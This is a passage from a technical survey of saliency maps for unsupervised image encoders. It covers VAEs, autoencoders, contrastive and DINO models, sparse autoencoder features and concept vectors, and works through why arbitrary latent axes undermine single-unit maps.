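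In a linear autoencoder, penalizing each latent unit by a different amount removes even the rotational ambiguity, according to *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020). The units then line up with the principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the data, so a designer can fix the axes without labels. The first unit has a statistical meaning, since it measures where an image lies along the direction in which the training images vary most, but that direction may not match any property a person would name.

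In a VAE with a standard normal prior, swapping two latent units or flipping the sign of one doesn't change the loss, provided the decoder changes to match. The Kullback–Leibler term is a sum with one contribution per unit, so a swap only reorders it. A flip replaces μ with −μ, but the term depends on μ only through μ². A unit's map can therefore go from positive to negative on the mouth while the model's loss stays the same.

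Rotations of a VAE take more care, because the answer depends on which quantity one looks at. The density that the model assigns to images is

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

A standard normal prior p(z) is equally dense in all directions, so if the representation is rotated and the decoder reverses the rotation, the model generates the same images with the same probabilities. Rolínek and colleagues state this formally and show that the training loss is also unchanged if the encoder may add any Gaussian noise to the representation.

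The usual encoder outputs one variance per unit for the noise it adds, so the noise in different units is independent (a "diagonal posterior"). Suppose the variances are 0.01 for unit 1 and 0.25 for unit 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both new units have a variance of 0.13, and their noise has a covariance of 0.12. The encoder cannot output this covariance, so it has to use independent noise in the new units, which changes the loss.

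Rolínek and colleagues show with a small linear decoder which axes come out ahead:

1. The decoder turns two latent units, x and y, into the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y.
2. Noise in the units causes an expected squared error of 50σ_x² + 3σ_y², where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1².
3. The Kullback–Leibler term makes small variances expensive. For simplicity, treat this as a fixed budget in which the two variances multiply to 1. The lowest possible error is then about 24.5, with little noise in x and a lot in y.
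4. Rotate the units by 45 degrees and let the decoder reverse the rotation. The error becomes 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y², and its lowest value is about 52.4.

The original axes do better because one unit matters far more than the other, so the model can encode that unit more precisely. In general, Rolínek and colleagues find that this pressure favours units whose effects on the decoded image are at right angles to each other, which resembles principal component analysis. Their title says "by accident" because the diagonal posterior was probably chosen to make the calculation easier.

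The preference disappears when the units have equal effects. In the three-pixel example, each unit changes one output pixel, and both changes are the same size. If this autoencoder were a VAE with the same variance in both units, the rotated version would have the same loss.

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained several models on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes that vary in known properties such as position and size. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its units separated these properties. The β-VAE averaged 0.33, compared with 0.12 for a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. This suggests that the diagonal posterior helps, but 0.33 is still far from 1, and the β-VAE's scores varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation was 0.15). On artificial data generated linearly from two underlying values, the β-VAE scored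 0.99.

The loss for contrastive encoders compares representations through their dot products. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that rotations, reflections and swaps of the axes preserve all dot products, so this loss cannot favour one set of axes over another.

| Model | Linear changes to the representation that leave the loss unchanged |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Any invertible change |
| Linear autoencoder, same weight penalty for all units | Rotations and reflections, including swaps and sign flips |
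| Linear autoencoder, different weight penalty for each unit | Sign flips |
| VAE with independent noise in each unit | Swaps and sign flips, plus rotations among units with equal noise |
| VAE with correlated noise allowed | Rotations and reflections |
| Contrastive encoder that compares dot products | Rotations and reflections |

### What unlabelled images cannot determine

Better training methods may not always produce what researchers call a disentangled representation, in which each nameable property has its own unit. For faces, one unit might give the head angle, another the skin brightness and a third the hair length. Rolínek and colleagues illustrate how easily a rotation can mix these properties. After one particular rotation, the first unit is 0.75 times the angle plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. The decoder can still draw the same face, but none of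 the units has a simple name any more.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled images alone. Suppose that d independent factors z₁ to z_d generate the images, with d greater than 1. Then there are infinitely many ways to convert z into another set of factors, f(z), such that

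- f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z, and
- every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

A second generator could start from f(z), convert it back to z, and draw the image as before. Both generators produce the same images with the same probabilities, so the images contain no evidence about which generator produced them. If an encoder's units match the factors of the first generator, they are mixtures of the factors of the second.

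If the factors are normally distributed, f can be a rotation. For other distributions, Locatello and colleagues replace each factor by its percentile, convert the percentile to the corresponding value of a normal distribution, rotate the resulting vector using a matrix with no zero entries, and then undo the two conversions. The rotation mixes all the factors, and the conversions give each new factor the same distribution as the old one.

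The proof assumes that the factors are statistically independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. It also assumes that the learner sees only images, with no labels or other hints, and that the generator could be anything. The last assumption is the most promising one to relax. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says that even unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity, but that real generators may have structure that leads some models to learn the right factors. The preference that Rolínek and colleagues found in VAEs could work this way if the properties people care about happen to differ in how much they change the image. Whether they do depends on the data, and is hard to check without labels.

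Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants on seven sets of mostly simple synthetic images, with 50 random starting points for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, because neither reconstruction error nor the other label-free measures they tried followed the scores consistently. The models are small and old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones, but the proof doesn't depend on model size.

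An autoencoder unit's index has no fixed meaning across training runs. Two autoencoders trained from different starting points may divide the same information between their units differently, so a saliency map of unit 7 in one is little help in understanding unit 7 in the other. Classifier outputs don't have this problem because the label list assigns each class, such as "dog", the same position in every run.

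### What should a substitute target satisfy?

Proposed substitutes for a class score include latent units, directions or reference images supplied by the user, similarity to the input's own representation, and the training loss. To replace a class score, a substitute should have a meaning that a person can state in a sentence. Lin and colleagues state this requirement explicitly and apply it both to single units and to substitutes built from the whole representation. "How much this face resembles the smiling faces in this folder" would qualify, but "the value of unit 7" would not unless someone has established what unit 7 measures.

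The map should also stay the same when someone changes the coordinates of the representation in a way that training leaves open. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue for this in the case of rotations and reflections, which leave all distances and angles between representations as they were. In terms of the weighting vector, if a rotation R turns the representation h into Rh, then v has to turn into Rv, because

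(Rv)ᵀRJ = vᵀRᵀRJ = vᵀJ

In the three-pixel example, v = (1, 0) has to become about (0.71, −0.71). Weighting the rotated maps by these values gives 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) − 0.71 × (−0.71, 0.71, 0), which is (1, 0, 0), the original map. A user who asks for "unit 1" in both models keeps v at (1, 0) and so gets two different maps.

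## Can the latent units stand in for classes, singly or together?

Despite the problem with coordinates, latent units are an obvious substitute for classes, because they require no labels, reference images or changes to the model. *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies Grad-CAM to a VAE. The method encodes the image, samples a latent vector z from the encoder's distribution, and backpropagates from one unit z_i, instead of a class score, to the encoder's last convolutional layer. The rest of Grad-CAM stays the same, including the last step of setting negative values to zero. A VAE with 32 latent units therefore has 32 maps per image, and Liu and colleagues suggest averaging them if the user wants only one.

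Their main application is finding anomalies. They train a VAE only on normal images, such as photographs of undamaged hazelnuts, then look for anything unusual in new images. Here they use a different target, the sum of all the latent means, s = μ₁ + … + μ_D. They reason that training pulls the representations of normal images towards a standard normal distribution, so an abnormal image should have unusual means, and the gradient of s should show which pixels are responsible.

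### Results on defects and brain scans

With a VAE trained only on handwritten 1s, the map for a 7 marks the horizontal bar at the top, which a person would also call the difference. Liu and colleagues also tested the maps on UCSD Ped1, a set of videos of a pedestrian walkway where the anomalies include cars and bicycles. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous pixel gets a higher value than a random normal one (0.5 is chance). Maps from three different encoder layers scored 0.89, 0.92 and 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the difference between each frame and the VAE's reconstruction.

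They also tested the method on MVTec-AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of objects and surfaces with every defect outlined. They report better results than four earlier methods on most objects. The table gives the method's AUROC for seven objects, alongside the scores of two autoencoders that locate defects by comparing the image with its reconstruction.

| Object | Autoencoder, squared error | Autoencoder, structural similarity | Map of the summed latent means |
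|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Hazelnut | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Screw | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Bottle | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Pill | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Zipper | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Capsule | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The walkway test is the fairer comparison because both scores come from the same kind of VAE. For MVTec-AD, Liu and colleagues copied the competitors' scores from the benchmark's paper and used a ResNet-18 encoder for their own maps, so some of the differences may come from the network. AUROC can also be misleadingly high when defects are small, because most normal pixels are easy to rule out. On screws, the map has the highest AUROC, but its best overlap with the true defects (the shared area divided by the combined area) is 0.17, compared with 0.34 for the squared-error autoencoder.

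Silva-Rodríguez, Naranjo and Dolz (2022) later tested, on brain scans, the version that combines the maps of single units, in *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation*. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which falls quickly when false alarms outnumber true anomalies. On MRI scans with tumours, the maps scored 0.312 and the plain reconstruction difference scored 0.273. On CT scans with bleeding, the maps scored 0.157 and the reconstruction difference 0.167. A method with no neural network, which equalises the brightness of the scan and marks the bright areas, scored 0.725 on the MRI scans and 0.313 on the CT scans. Both the maps and the reconstruction difference did poorly on this task, and the maps were at best a modest improvement.

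### What does the sum of the units measure?

In the three-pixel autoencoder, the two units add up to x₁ + x₂, so the map of the sum is (1, 1, 0). After the rotation by 45 degrees, the new units add up to √2 × x₂, so the map is (0, 1.41, 0) and no longer includes the first pixel. If the second unit changes sign instead, the sum is x₁ − x₂ and the map is (1, −1, 0). All three versions reconstruct every image identically.

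Sign flips are the more serious problem for a VAE, because they never change its loss. With 32 units there are over four billion combinations of signs, and nothing in the training favours one over another.

Averaging the unit maps doesn't solve this, because Grad-CAM sets the negative values in each map to zero before averaging. Applying the same rule to the pixel gradients in the example gives an average of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the original units, (0.35, 0.71, 0) after the rotation and (0.5, 0, 0) after the sign flip.

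The sum is also a poor measure of how unusual an image is. Latent means of (3, −3) are far from the centre of the distribution, but they add up to 0, just like the typical means (0, 0). The squared length μ₁² + … + μ_D² measures distance from the centre, and rotations and sign flips don't change it.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest why the maps found bicycles and broken hazelnuts. They compared Grad-CAM maps computed from the latent means with plain activation maps, which are the unweighted average of a layer's feature maps and use no gradient or target. In a VAE trained on healthy brain slices, the two had a correlation of 0.98. They conclude that the gradient does little more than rescale the map.

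If this also holds for the VAEs of Liu and colleagues, the choice of target hardly mattered, because the maps mostly show where the encoder is active. An encoder may well respond strongly to a bicycle on a walkway whichever latent units are the target. However, the 0.98 comes from one type of image, and Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues built their own gradient-based method on the encoder's first convolutional block. The weights could matter more in deeper layers, where feature maps respond to more specific things.

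The theory behind the anomaly maps is also unsettled. Liu and colleagues expect anomalies to produce larger gradients, but Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a rival method, CAVGA, assumes the opposite and marks as anomalous the regions its map leaves out. In their tests, anomalies produced larger activations, as Liu and colleagues would predict, and CAVGA had the lowest score on the tumour scans, 0.056. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues then dropped the gradients and trained a VAE to spread its activation evenly over healthy tissue, which raised the tumour score to 0.850.

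### Maps with no target at all

If the target makes so little difference, one could leave it out on purpose. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, replace Grad-CAM's gradient weights with weights computed from the feature maps alone:

1. Write the output of the last convolutional layer as a matrix A, with one row per grid position and one column per feature map (or channel).
2. Factorise it as A = UΣVᵀ, the singular value decomposition. The first column of V, written V₁, is the weighting of the channels that captures as much of A as a single weighting can.
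3. The map is A × V₁, one number per position.

Suppose a layer has four positions and three channels, with activations (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The first two channels rise and fall together, so V₁ is about (0.89, 0.45, 0) and the map is (4.47, 2.24, 0, 0). The third channel makes up a second, weaker component, which Eigen-CAM leaves out. If a latent unit depended only on that channel, only the third position would affect it, but the map is zero there.

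Eigen-CAM passes the coordinate test from the previous section because its calculation uses no latent units. It is also closely related to the plain activation map. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, V₁ can be chosen with no negative entries. The map is then a weighted average of the feature maps with no negative weights.

Muhammad and Yeasin tested Eigen-CAM on ImageNet classifiers by drawing a box around the bright part of each map and comparing it with the object's true location. With VGG-16, the localisation error was 47.67%, against 56.51% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-101 it was 55.26%, lower than Grad-CAM's 64.84% but higher than the 48.34% of CAM, the method that Grad-CAM generalises. These figures are hard to compare because Muhammad and Yeasin scored Eigen-CAM on every validation image, whereas the overlaps for the earlier methods cover only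 images that the classifier got right.

Muhammad and Yeasin also altered photographs imperceptibly so that the classifier gave a wrong answer. The Grad-CAM maps changed but the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost the same, which they count as robustness. But the classifier's answer changed, and a map that stays the same cannot explain that change. The same objection applied to Guided Backpropagation in the panda example. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) also uses Eigen-CAM, but excludes it from a test of whether maps change with the class because it produces only one map per image.

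Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, argue that Eigen-CAM loses information in step 1, where it flattens the height and width of the grid into a single list of positions. Their alternative keeps the feature maps as a three-dimensional array F and applies the Tucker decomposition:

F = S ×₁ A⁽¹⁾ ×₂ A⁽²⁾ ×₃ A⁽³⁾

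Here ×_n means multiplication along the nth dimension. The three matrices hold perpendicular directions for the channels, rows and columns of the grid, and the core S records how strongly the directions combine. The first column of A⁽¹⁾ contains the channel weights. The Tucker saliency map is the absolute value of the sum of the feature maps with these weights.

A "multivector" version computes one map for every column, multiplies each by its singular value divided by the largest, and adds them up. The same extension works for Eigen-CAM. In the small example, the singular values are 5 and 1, so the third position gets 0.2 instead of zero.

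Bouayed and colleagues tested all four versions on classifiers and on five self-supervised encoders. Their main measure, the average drop, is how far the probability of the correct class falls, as a percentage, when they multiply the image by the map, so lower is better. For the self-supervised encoders, they took the probabilities from separate classifiers.

| Test | Eigen-CAM | Multivector Eigen-CAM | Tucker | Multivector Tucker |
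|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier, average drop | 38.5% | 22.7% | 16.9% | 16.3% |
| VGG-16 classifier, average drop | 47.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 22.0% |
| Five self-supervised encoders, average drop | 32–42% | 16–19% | 15–21% | 14–18% |
| Five self-supervised encoders, overlap with object outlines | 21–26% | 27–38% | 28–40% | 34–41% |

Grad-CAM, which uses the class, had an average drop of 13.0% on ResNet-50 and 17.6% on VGG-16. The Tucker maps come fairly close without a class, but take about 2.5 times as long to compute as Eigen-CAM. The average drop tends to be lower for maps that cover a lot of the image, since a map that is 1 everywhere removes nothing and has a drop of zero. The overlap with object outlines doesn't have this weakness, and it also improved.

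The improvement is probably real, but the explanation for it is doubtful. Flattened into a matrix with one row per channel, the Tucker formula becomes

F₍₁₎ = A⁽¹⁾ S₍₁₎ Qᵀ

where Q combines A⁽²⁾ and A⁽³⁾. The standard algorithm fills A⁽¹⁾ with the singular vectors of F₍₁₎, and F₍₁₎ is just Eigen-CAM's matrix turned on its side. Bouayed and colleagues refine this starting point iteratively. But with matrices of full size, as in their formula, Q is orthogonal and the refinement has no effect on A⁽¹⁾. The channel weights should therefore be the same as Eigen-CAM's, and they would stay the same even if someone shuffled the grid positions.

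The gain must then come from something else. Bouayed and colleagues attribute part of it to the absolute value. This would matter if their Eigen-CAM code first subtracts each channel's mean or leaves the sign of V₁ arbitrary, in which case the wrong sign would invert the map.

An example from Bouayed and colleagues shows what a map without a target can reveal. For a photograph of a gymnast, a classifier's maps mark the gymnast and the balance beam, while a self-supervised encoder's maps also mark the crowd behind her. Bouayed and colleagues suggest that contrastive training makes the background useful because the crowd helps to distinguish this photograph from others. This is plausible, but the map shows only that the layer is active at the crowd, and it would look the same if later layers discarded that activity.

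### Pooling the units without choosing axes

To find out which pixels affect the encoder's final output, one has to differentiate that output. The Jacobian J offers a way to do this for all the latent units together without depending on their axes. Column i of J lists the derivatives of every unit with respect to pixel i, and its length is

N_i = √((∂h₁/∂x_i)² + … + (∂h_k/∂x_i)²)

The length of column i measures how far the representation moves when pixel i changes slightly. Rotating or reflecting the representation can change a column's direction but not its length. In the three-pixel autoencoder, the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the map is (1, 1, 0). After the 45° rotation, the columns are about (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), and the map is still (1, 1, 0).

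The squares are necessary. Adding up absolute values would also prevent cancellation, but the result would depend on the axes. For example, if two pixels have columns (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.41, so the second pixel appears more important. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the totals to 1.41 and 1, which reverses the order. The sum of squares is 1 for both pixels before and after the rotation.

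Rescaling does change the column lengths. If the encoder multiplies its first unit by 10 and the decoder divides it by 10, the map of the example becomes (10, 1, 0). This isn't a problem for VAEs or for contrastive encoders that compare dot products, since their losses penalise such a change, but a plain autoencoder's loss doesn't. For a plain autoencoder, one can instead measure how far the reconstruction moves, using the column lengths of the decoder's Jacobian multiplied by the encoder's. In the example this gives (1, 1, 0) under any invertible change to the representation that the decoder undoes, because the reconstruction stays the same.

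Computing N_i exactly takes one backward pass per latent unit. Estimating it takes less computation and involves setting each entry of the weighting vector v to +1 or −1 at random, computing the map vᵀJ, and squaring its values. On average the squares equal N_i², because the products of different units cancel out. In the rotated example, v = (1, 1) gives (0, 1.41, 0) and v = (1, −1) gives (1.41, 0, 0). Their squares, (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0), average to (1, 1, 0).

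The signs of a VAE's latent units are arbitrary, so the gradient of the sum of the latent means amounts to a single draw with random signs. Averaging the squared gradients over many such draws would give a reliable estimate of the column lengths.

The drawback of pooling is that N_i merges everything the representation encodes. In a face model, a pixel may score highly because it affects the head angle, the hair length or the lighting, and the map looks the same in each case.

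### Does disentanglement make single units usable?

If each unit really did encode one property, single-unit maps would preserve the distinctions that pooling loses. Liu and colleagues show examples in which a unit's map marks the same region across different images. They also use the maps in training, on the assumption that units with different meanings should depend on different parts of the image. For the maps A¹ and A² of two units, they add a penalty to the loss:

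L_AD = 2 × Σ min(A¹, A²) / Σ (A¹ + A²)

The sums run over all pixels. The penalty is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they don't overlap anywhere. FactorVAE is a type of VAE that already penalizes statistical dependence between units. Adding the overlap penalty to it raised the best disentanglement score on the simple shapes of dSprites from about 0.82 to about 0.90, with a similar reconstruction error. These are best results rather than averages, and Locatello and colleagues found that such scores depend heavily on the random starting point, so a difference of 0.08 is only weak evidence.

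Crabbé and van der Schaar asked whether more disentangled units have more distinct maps. They used β-VAEs and TC-VAEs, in which a larger β puts more pressure on the units to separate. For each type they trained 20 models at β = 1, 5 and 10, once on handwritten digits (MNIST) with three latent units and once on dSprites with six. They then computed a Gradient SHAP map for the mean of each unit and correlated the maps of each pair of units.

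On MNIST, the unit maps became slightly less correlated with each other as β rose (Spearman rank correlation with β of −0.15). On dSprites, raising β to separate the units made their maps more correlated (0.43).

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain this with the position and scale of a shape, which are separate properties that an encoder can both determine from the shape's edges. For example, if a white bar lies on a black background, brightening the pixel just beyond its left or right end makes the bar one pixel wider and moves its centre half a pixel towards that end. For the left and right pixels respectively, the map for width is (1, 1) and the map for position is (−0.5, 0.5). The signs differ, but with absolute values, or on any display that shows only brightness, both maps mark the two ends equally.

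The assumption behind Liu and colleagues' penalty can therefore be false. Two units that separately encode position and width would have heavily overlapping maps, and the penalty would push the model away from this solution.

For each dataset, Crabbé and van der Schaar also picked the model with the least correlated maps out of the 120 and examined those maps by eye, but even these were hard to interpret. One unit of the MNIST model reacted to one image but not to another that looked similar. In the dSprites model, a unit's map marked the interior of one square but only the edges of another. This conflicts with the consistent regions that Liu and colleagues show, but their Grad-CAM maps are coarser and may not show shifts between an edge and the interior next to it.

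Even a consistent map would show only the location of the pixels that affect a unit. In the case of the bar, that location doesn't reveal which property the unit measures. To find that out, a user still has to vary the unit and watch how the decoded picture changes.

### Sparse units as targets

More recent work gets its units from a second model. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h of an existing network as its input and learns to reconstruct them from a vector z, whose components researchers call features. In the version that Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe, z = ReLU(W(h − b)), there are many more features than activations, and the loss is

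‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The second term pushes most features to zero for any given input, so that each one can specialise. It also removes the freedom to rotate. The vector (1, 0) costs 1, but rotated by 45 degrees it becomes (0.71, 0.71) and costs 1.41. Sparsity therefore gives the axes a special status without labels, although nothing guarantees that the favoured axes match properties with names.

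*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) computes Grad-CAM for such features, using a feature's activation in place of the class score. These features can be negative, so the method takes the absolute value of the weighted sum, whereas Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. For a photograph of a golf ball, the map of the strongest feature covers the ball. A second feature responds to the ball's surface texture, and two more respond to parts of the club.

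Flovik also tested whether the network's predictions depend on the features. The network classified a picture containing a church and a golf ball as "church". Weakening the connections that carry the church feature changed the prediction to "golf ball". Over the whole test set, the same edit reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. This supports a feature's name better than a map alone does. But the method still relied on labels, because the network was a classifier and Flovik found the church feature by averaging activations over images labelled "church".

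Han and colleagues study CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions. It divides the image into patches and exchanges information between them at every layer. People usually interpret a sparse feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues instead treat the activation at such a patch as the target and trace it back to the input. A feature they call "despair" is most active on a patch of bare floor, but the attribution highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

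To check the maps, they started from a blank image, inserted patches in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. Ordering the patches by attribution worked better than ordering them by activation across the layers they tested. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers did better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. A 2026 follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, also reports that attribution generally works better than activation in its tests.

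Han and colleagues also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches were not where the evidence was. Few features before layer 9 had this mismatch, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The judgements are subjective, but the pattern makes sense because patches have exchanged more information by the later layers. This mismatch also limits what one can conclude from the correlation of 0.98 in the brain-scan VAE. That encoder was convolutional, so activity in its early layers stays close to the pixels that cause it. In the later layers of a transformer, a map of activations can mark the wrong place, with or without Eigen-CAM's weights.

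Two papers from 2026 address information missing from a feature's map. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) starts with a feature of the token that summarises the whole image and uses gradients to find the patch features that are both active and influential for it. It then changes the patches in the direction of those features and decodes the result into a picture, to show what the feature responds to as well as where.

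*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that ordinary sparse autoencoders, which treat each patch separately, often split one concept across several features. Neighbouring patches of the same object then activate different features, which leaves holes in the activation maps. The paper proposes estimating part of each patch's features from its neighbours. Without this change, a user who wants a map for a whole dog may have to combine several features and decide how much weight to give each one.

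## Can concepts or reference images supplied by the user replace the class?

A user who wants to know which pixels make a face look happy may need only a set of smiling faces and a set of other faces, rather than a latent unit that measures smiling. The encoder turns each face into a representation, and subtracting the average representation of the other faces from that of the smiling faces gives a "smile" direction. People had already used such directions to edit pictures. Brocki and Chung show that adding the "smile" direction to a face's representation and decoding the result changes the features associated with a smile and leaves most others unchanged. They then use the same direction to define a target for saliency maps.

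### Concept saliency maps

The method has five steps:

1. Train a VAE, or take one that someone has already trained, and encode the images.
2. Choose an attribute, such as smiling, and collect images with it and images without it.
3. Average the representations in each group and subtract. The result is the concept vector, z_c = mean(with) − mean(without).
4. Encode the image to be explained and take the dot product of its representation z with the concept vector. Brocki and Chung call this number the concept score, S = z_c · z.
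5. Differentiate S with respect to the pixels.

The map is vᵀJ with v = z_c, so the user's examples determine the weight of each latent unit. The rest of the saliency method can stay the same.

The three-pixel autoencoder, whose representation is (x₁, x₂), can serve as a toy face model in which the first pixel shows the lips and the second the eyelids. If faces with lipstick have an average representation of (5, 3) and faces without it (3, 2), the concept vector for lipstick is (2, 1) and the map is (2, 1, 0).

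The concept score amounts to a simple classifier, which assigns an image to the group with the nearer average. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, then

‖z − μ₋‖² − ‖z − μ₊‖² = 2 z · (μ₊ − μ₋) + constant

The left side is positive when z is closer to the lipstick faces, and its gradient is twice that of the concept score. For the input (3, 1, 5), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. This is below 10.5, the score of the point halfway between the averages, so the classifier would predict "no lipstick". Brocki and Chung mention that they got the idea for the score from earlier work that used this dot product as a classifier.

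Concept maps therefore resemble the contrasts between two classes discussed earlier, with "lipstick" as one class and "no lipstick" as the other. They also pass the rotation test, because rotating the representation rotates both averages and their difference with it, so the map stays the same.

### Faces and genes

Brocki and Chung tried the method on CelebA, a set of 202,593 face photographs, each labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Their VAE had 400 latent units, and they computed the averages from 2,000 images per attribute. They drew the maps with two modified forms of backpropagation, Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient. Rectified Gradient passes a gradient back through a ReLU only if the gradient multiplied by the unit's activation exceeds a threshold.

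The maps often marked the region a person would expect, such as the eyebrows or the hat. For smiling, Guided Backpropagation emphasised the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient emphasised the teeth and cheeks. The concept was the same, so the difference comes from the backward rule. Brocki and Chung judged these maps by eye, using the images with the highest concept scores, which are probably the easiest cases.

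Their other experiment had no attribute labels. Researchers had counted RNA molecules for up to 16,573 genes at 267 spots on a slice of a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that processes smell. The counts for each gene form a small picture of where it is active, and Brocki and Chung trained a VAE on these pictures.

The concept vector for each tissue layer was the average of 50 gene representations, the ones that correlated most strongly with the representation of a gene known to be active in that layer. The known genes were *Penk* for the inner granular cell layer, *Doc2g* for the glomerular layer and *Kctd12* for the outer layer. With the granular concept as the target, the map for another gene, *Itm2b*, was concentrated on the inner layer and almost blank in the outer layers.

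Three well-understood genes replaced thousands of labels. But a map that copied the picture of an inner-layer gene would also be bright in the inner layer. A stronger test would be to draw maps of *Itm2b* for all three concepts and check that they differ.

The gene concepts also appear to be plain averages, with no second group subtracted. In the toy face model, the average of the lipstick faces alone would give the map (5, 3, 0), and the average of the other faces would give (3, 2, 0). The two maps are similar because each average mostly reflects what all faces have in common, and subtracting one from the other removes that common part.

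### Attributes that make poor concepts

The difference between averages can be computed for any two groups of images, so the method always returns a map, even when the attribute is poorly defined. Brocki and Chung warn about "oval face" and "rosy cheeks", which are matters of degree, and about "attractive" and "young", which are subjective and whose examples may share no visible feature. A map for "attractive" would show only what distinguished the faces that the annotators called attractive.

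Correlated attributes are harder to notice. "Heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" often occur together in CelebA, and Brocki and Chung describe their representations as intertwined. In the toy model, the lipstick map (2, 1, 0) marks the eyelids half as strongly as the lips, although the eyelids have no lipstick on them. The map is correct because the concept score does depend on the eyelid pixel, but "lipstick" is the wrong name for the concept.

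Choosing the groups more carefully can help. If the faces without lipstick had as much eye make-up as the others, their average might be (3, 3), which would give a concept vector of (2, 0) and a map of (2, 0, 0). But the user has to think of the confounding attribute and find suitable images.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the problem by averaging parts of images instead of whole ones. The method is for classifiers and gets a list of visual attributes for each class from an existing procedure that uses vision-language models. A segmentation model that accepts text descriptions then finds regions that match an attribute, such as a bird's yellow beak. The concept vector is the average representation of these regions minus the average for other concepts' regions. A "beak" vector built this way is less influenced by the sky that tends to surround birds. The approach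 suits concepts that occupy a particular part of an image, so it would be of little use for "young".

### The black square

Saliency maps can miss some attributes even when they are well defined. Brocki and Chung noticed that their map for eyeglasses highlighted the right region of the face but not the glasses themselves. Bright areas of an image could also be highlighted when they had nothing to do with the attribute. The map for "wearing hat", for example, also marked teeth and parts of a racket.

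To test whether the concept or the gradient caused the problem, they inserted a black square into some face images and a blue square into others, and computed a concept vector for each colour. They calculated concept scores for 20,000 images per colour, half of which contained the square. For both colours, the scores separated images with and without the square well. The map marked the blue square clearly. For the black square, the map correctly showed almost nothing of the face, but it highlighted only parts of the square's edges. The encoder and the concept score had both detected the black square, so the problem had to be in how they calculated the gradient.

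Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, traced the problem to the last step of Rectified Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Black has the value 0, so a black pixel always scores zero, however important it is. The same happens in Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. They confirmed this on a classifier that detected black boxes in photographs with 99.8% accuracy. Every saliency value inside the box was exactly zero, and the box appeared in the map once they removed the multiplication. The same change revealed dark sunglasses in the face VAE. If the pixels are rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, middle grey has the value 0 instead, and grey owls are hidden.

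This explains the black square if the map came from Rectified Gradient, but the 2019 paper doesn't say which of the two methods produced it. Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, but it tends to reproduce parts of the image by adding up the filters that match each patch. A black patch is all zeros, so its dot product with every filter is zero and, apart from the effect of constant terms in the network, there is nothing to reproduce. A blue patch matches some filters, and a patch on the black square's edge contains some of the face. This would also produce the observed pattern, though nobody seems to have tested it.

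The plain gradient has neither problem. Brightening a black pixel can change the concept score as much as brightening any other.

### How much does the map depend on the concept?

Guided Backpropagation gives almost the same map for every class of a classifier, so its concept maps may contain little information about the concept. Nie and colleagues' explanation for this also applies to encoders, with the concept vector in place of the class.

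The square experiment is some evidence that the concept influences the map. The face nearly vanished from the map when the target was a square, whereas the map for smiling marked parts of the face. But the two maps came from different pictures, and Brocki and Chung report no comparison of two concepts on the same face.

Later work makes this comparison for a different type of model. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use an encoder called DINO, which learned from unlabelled images. It represents every patch of the image by a vector (a token) and adds a further token that summarises the whole image. The concept vector is the average summary token of a few example images, and the target is its dot product with the summary token of the image to be explained. The gradient goes back only as far as the tokens T_i that enter the last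 block of the network. The value for patch i is

S_i = Σ_j T_ij × ∂S/∂T_ij

where j runs over the components of the token. This method also multiplies by its input, but the input here consists of tokens, and the token of a black patch is generally not zero.

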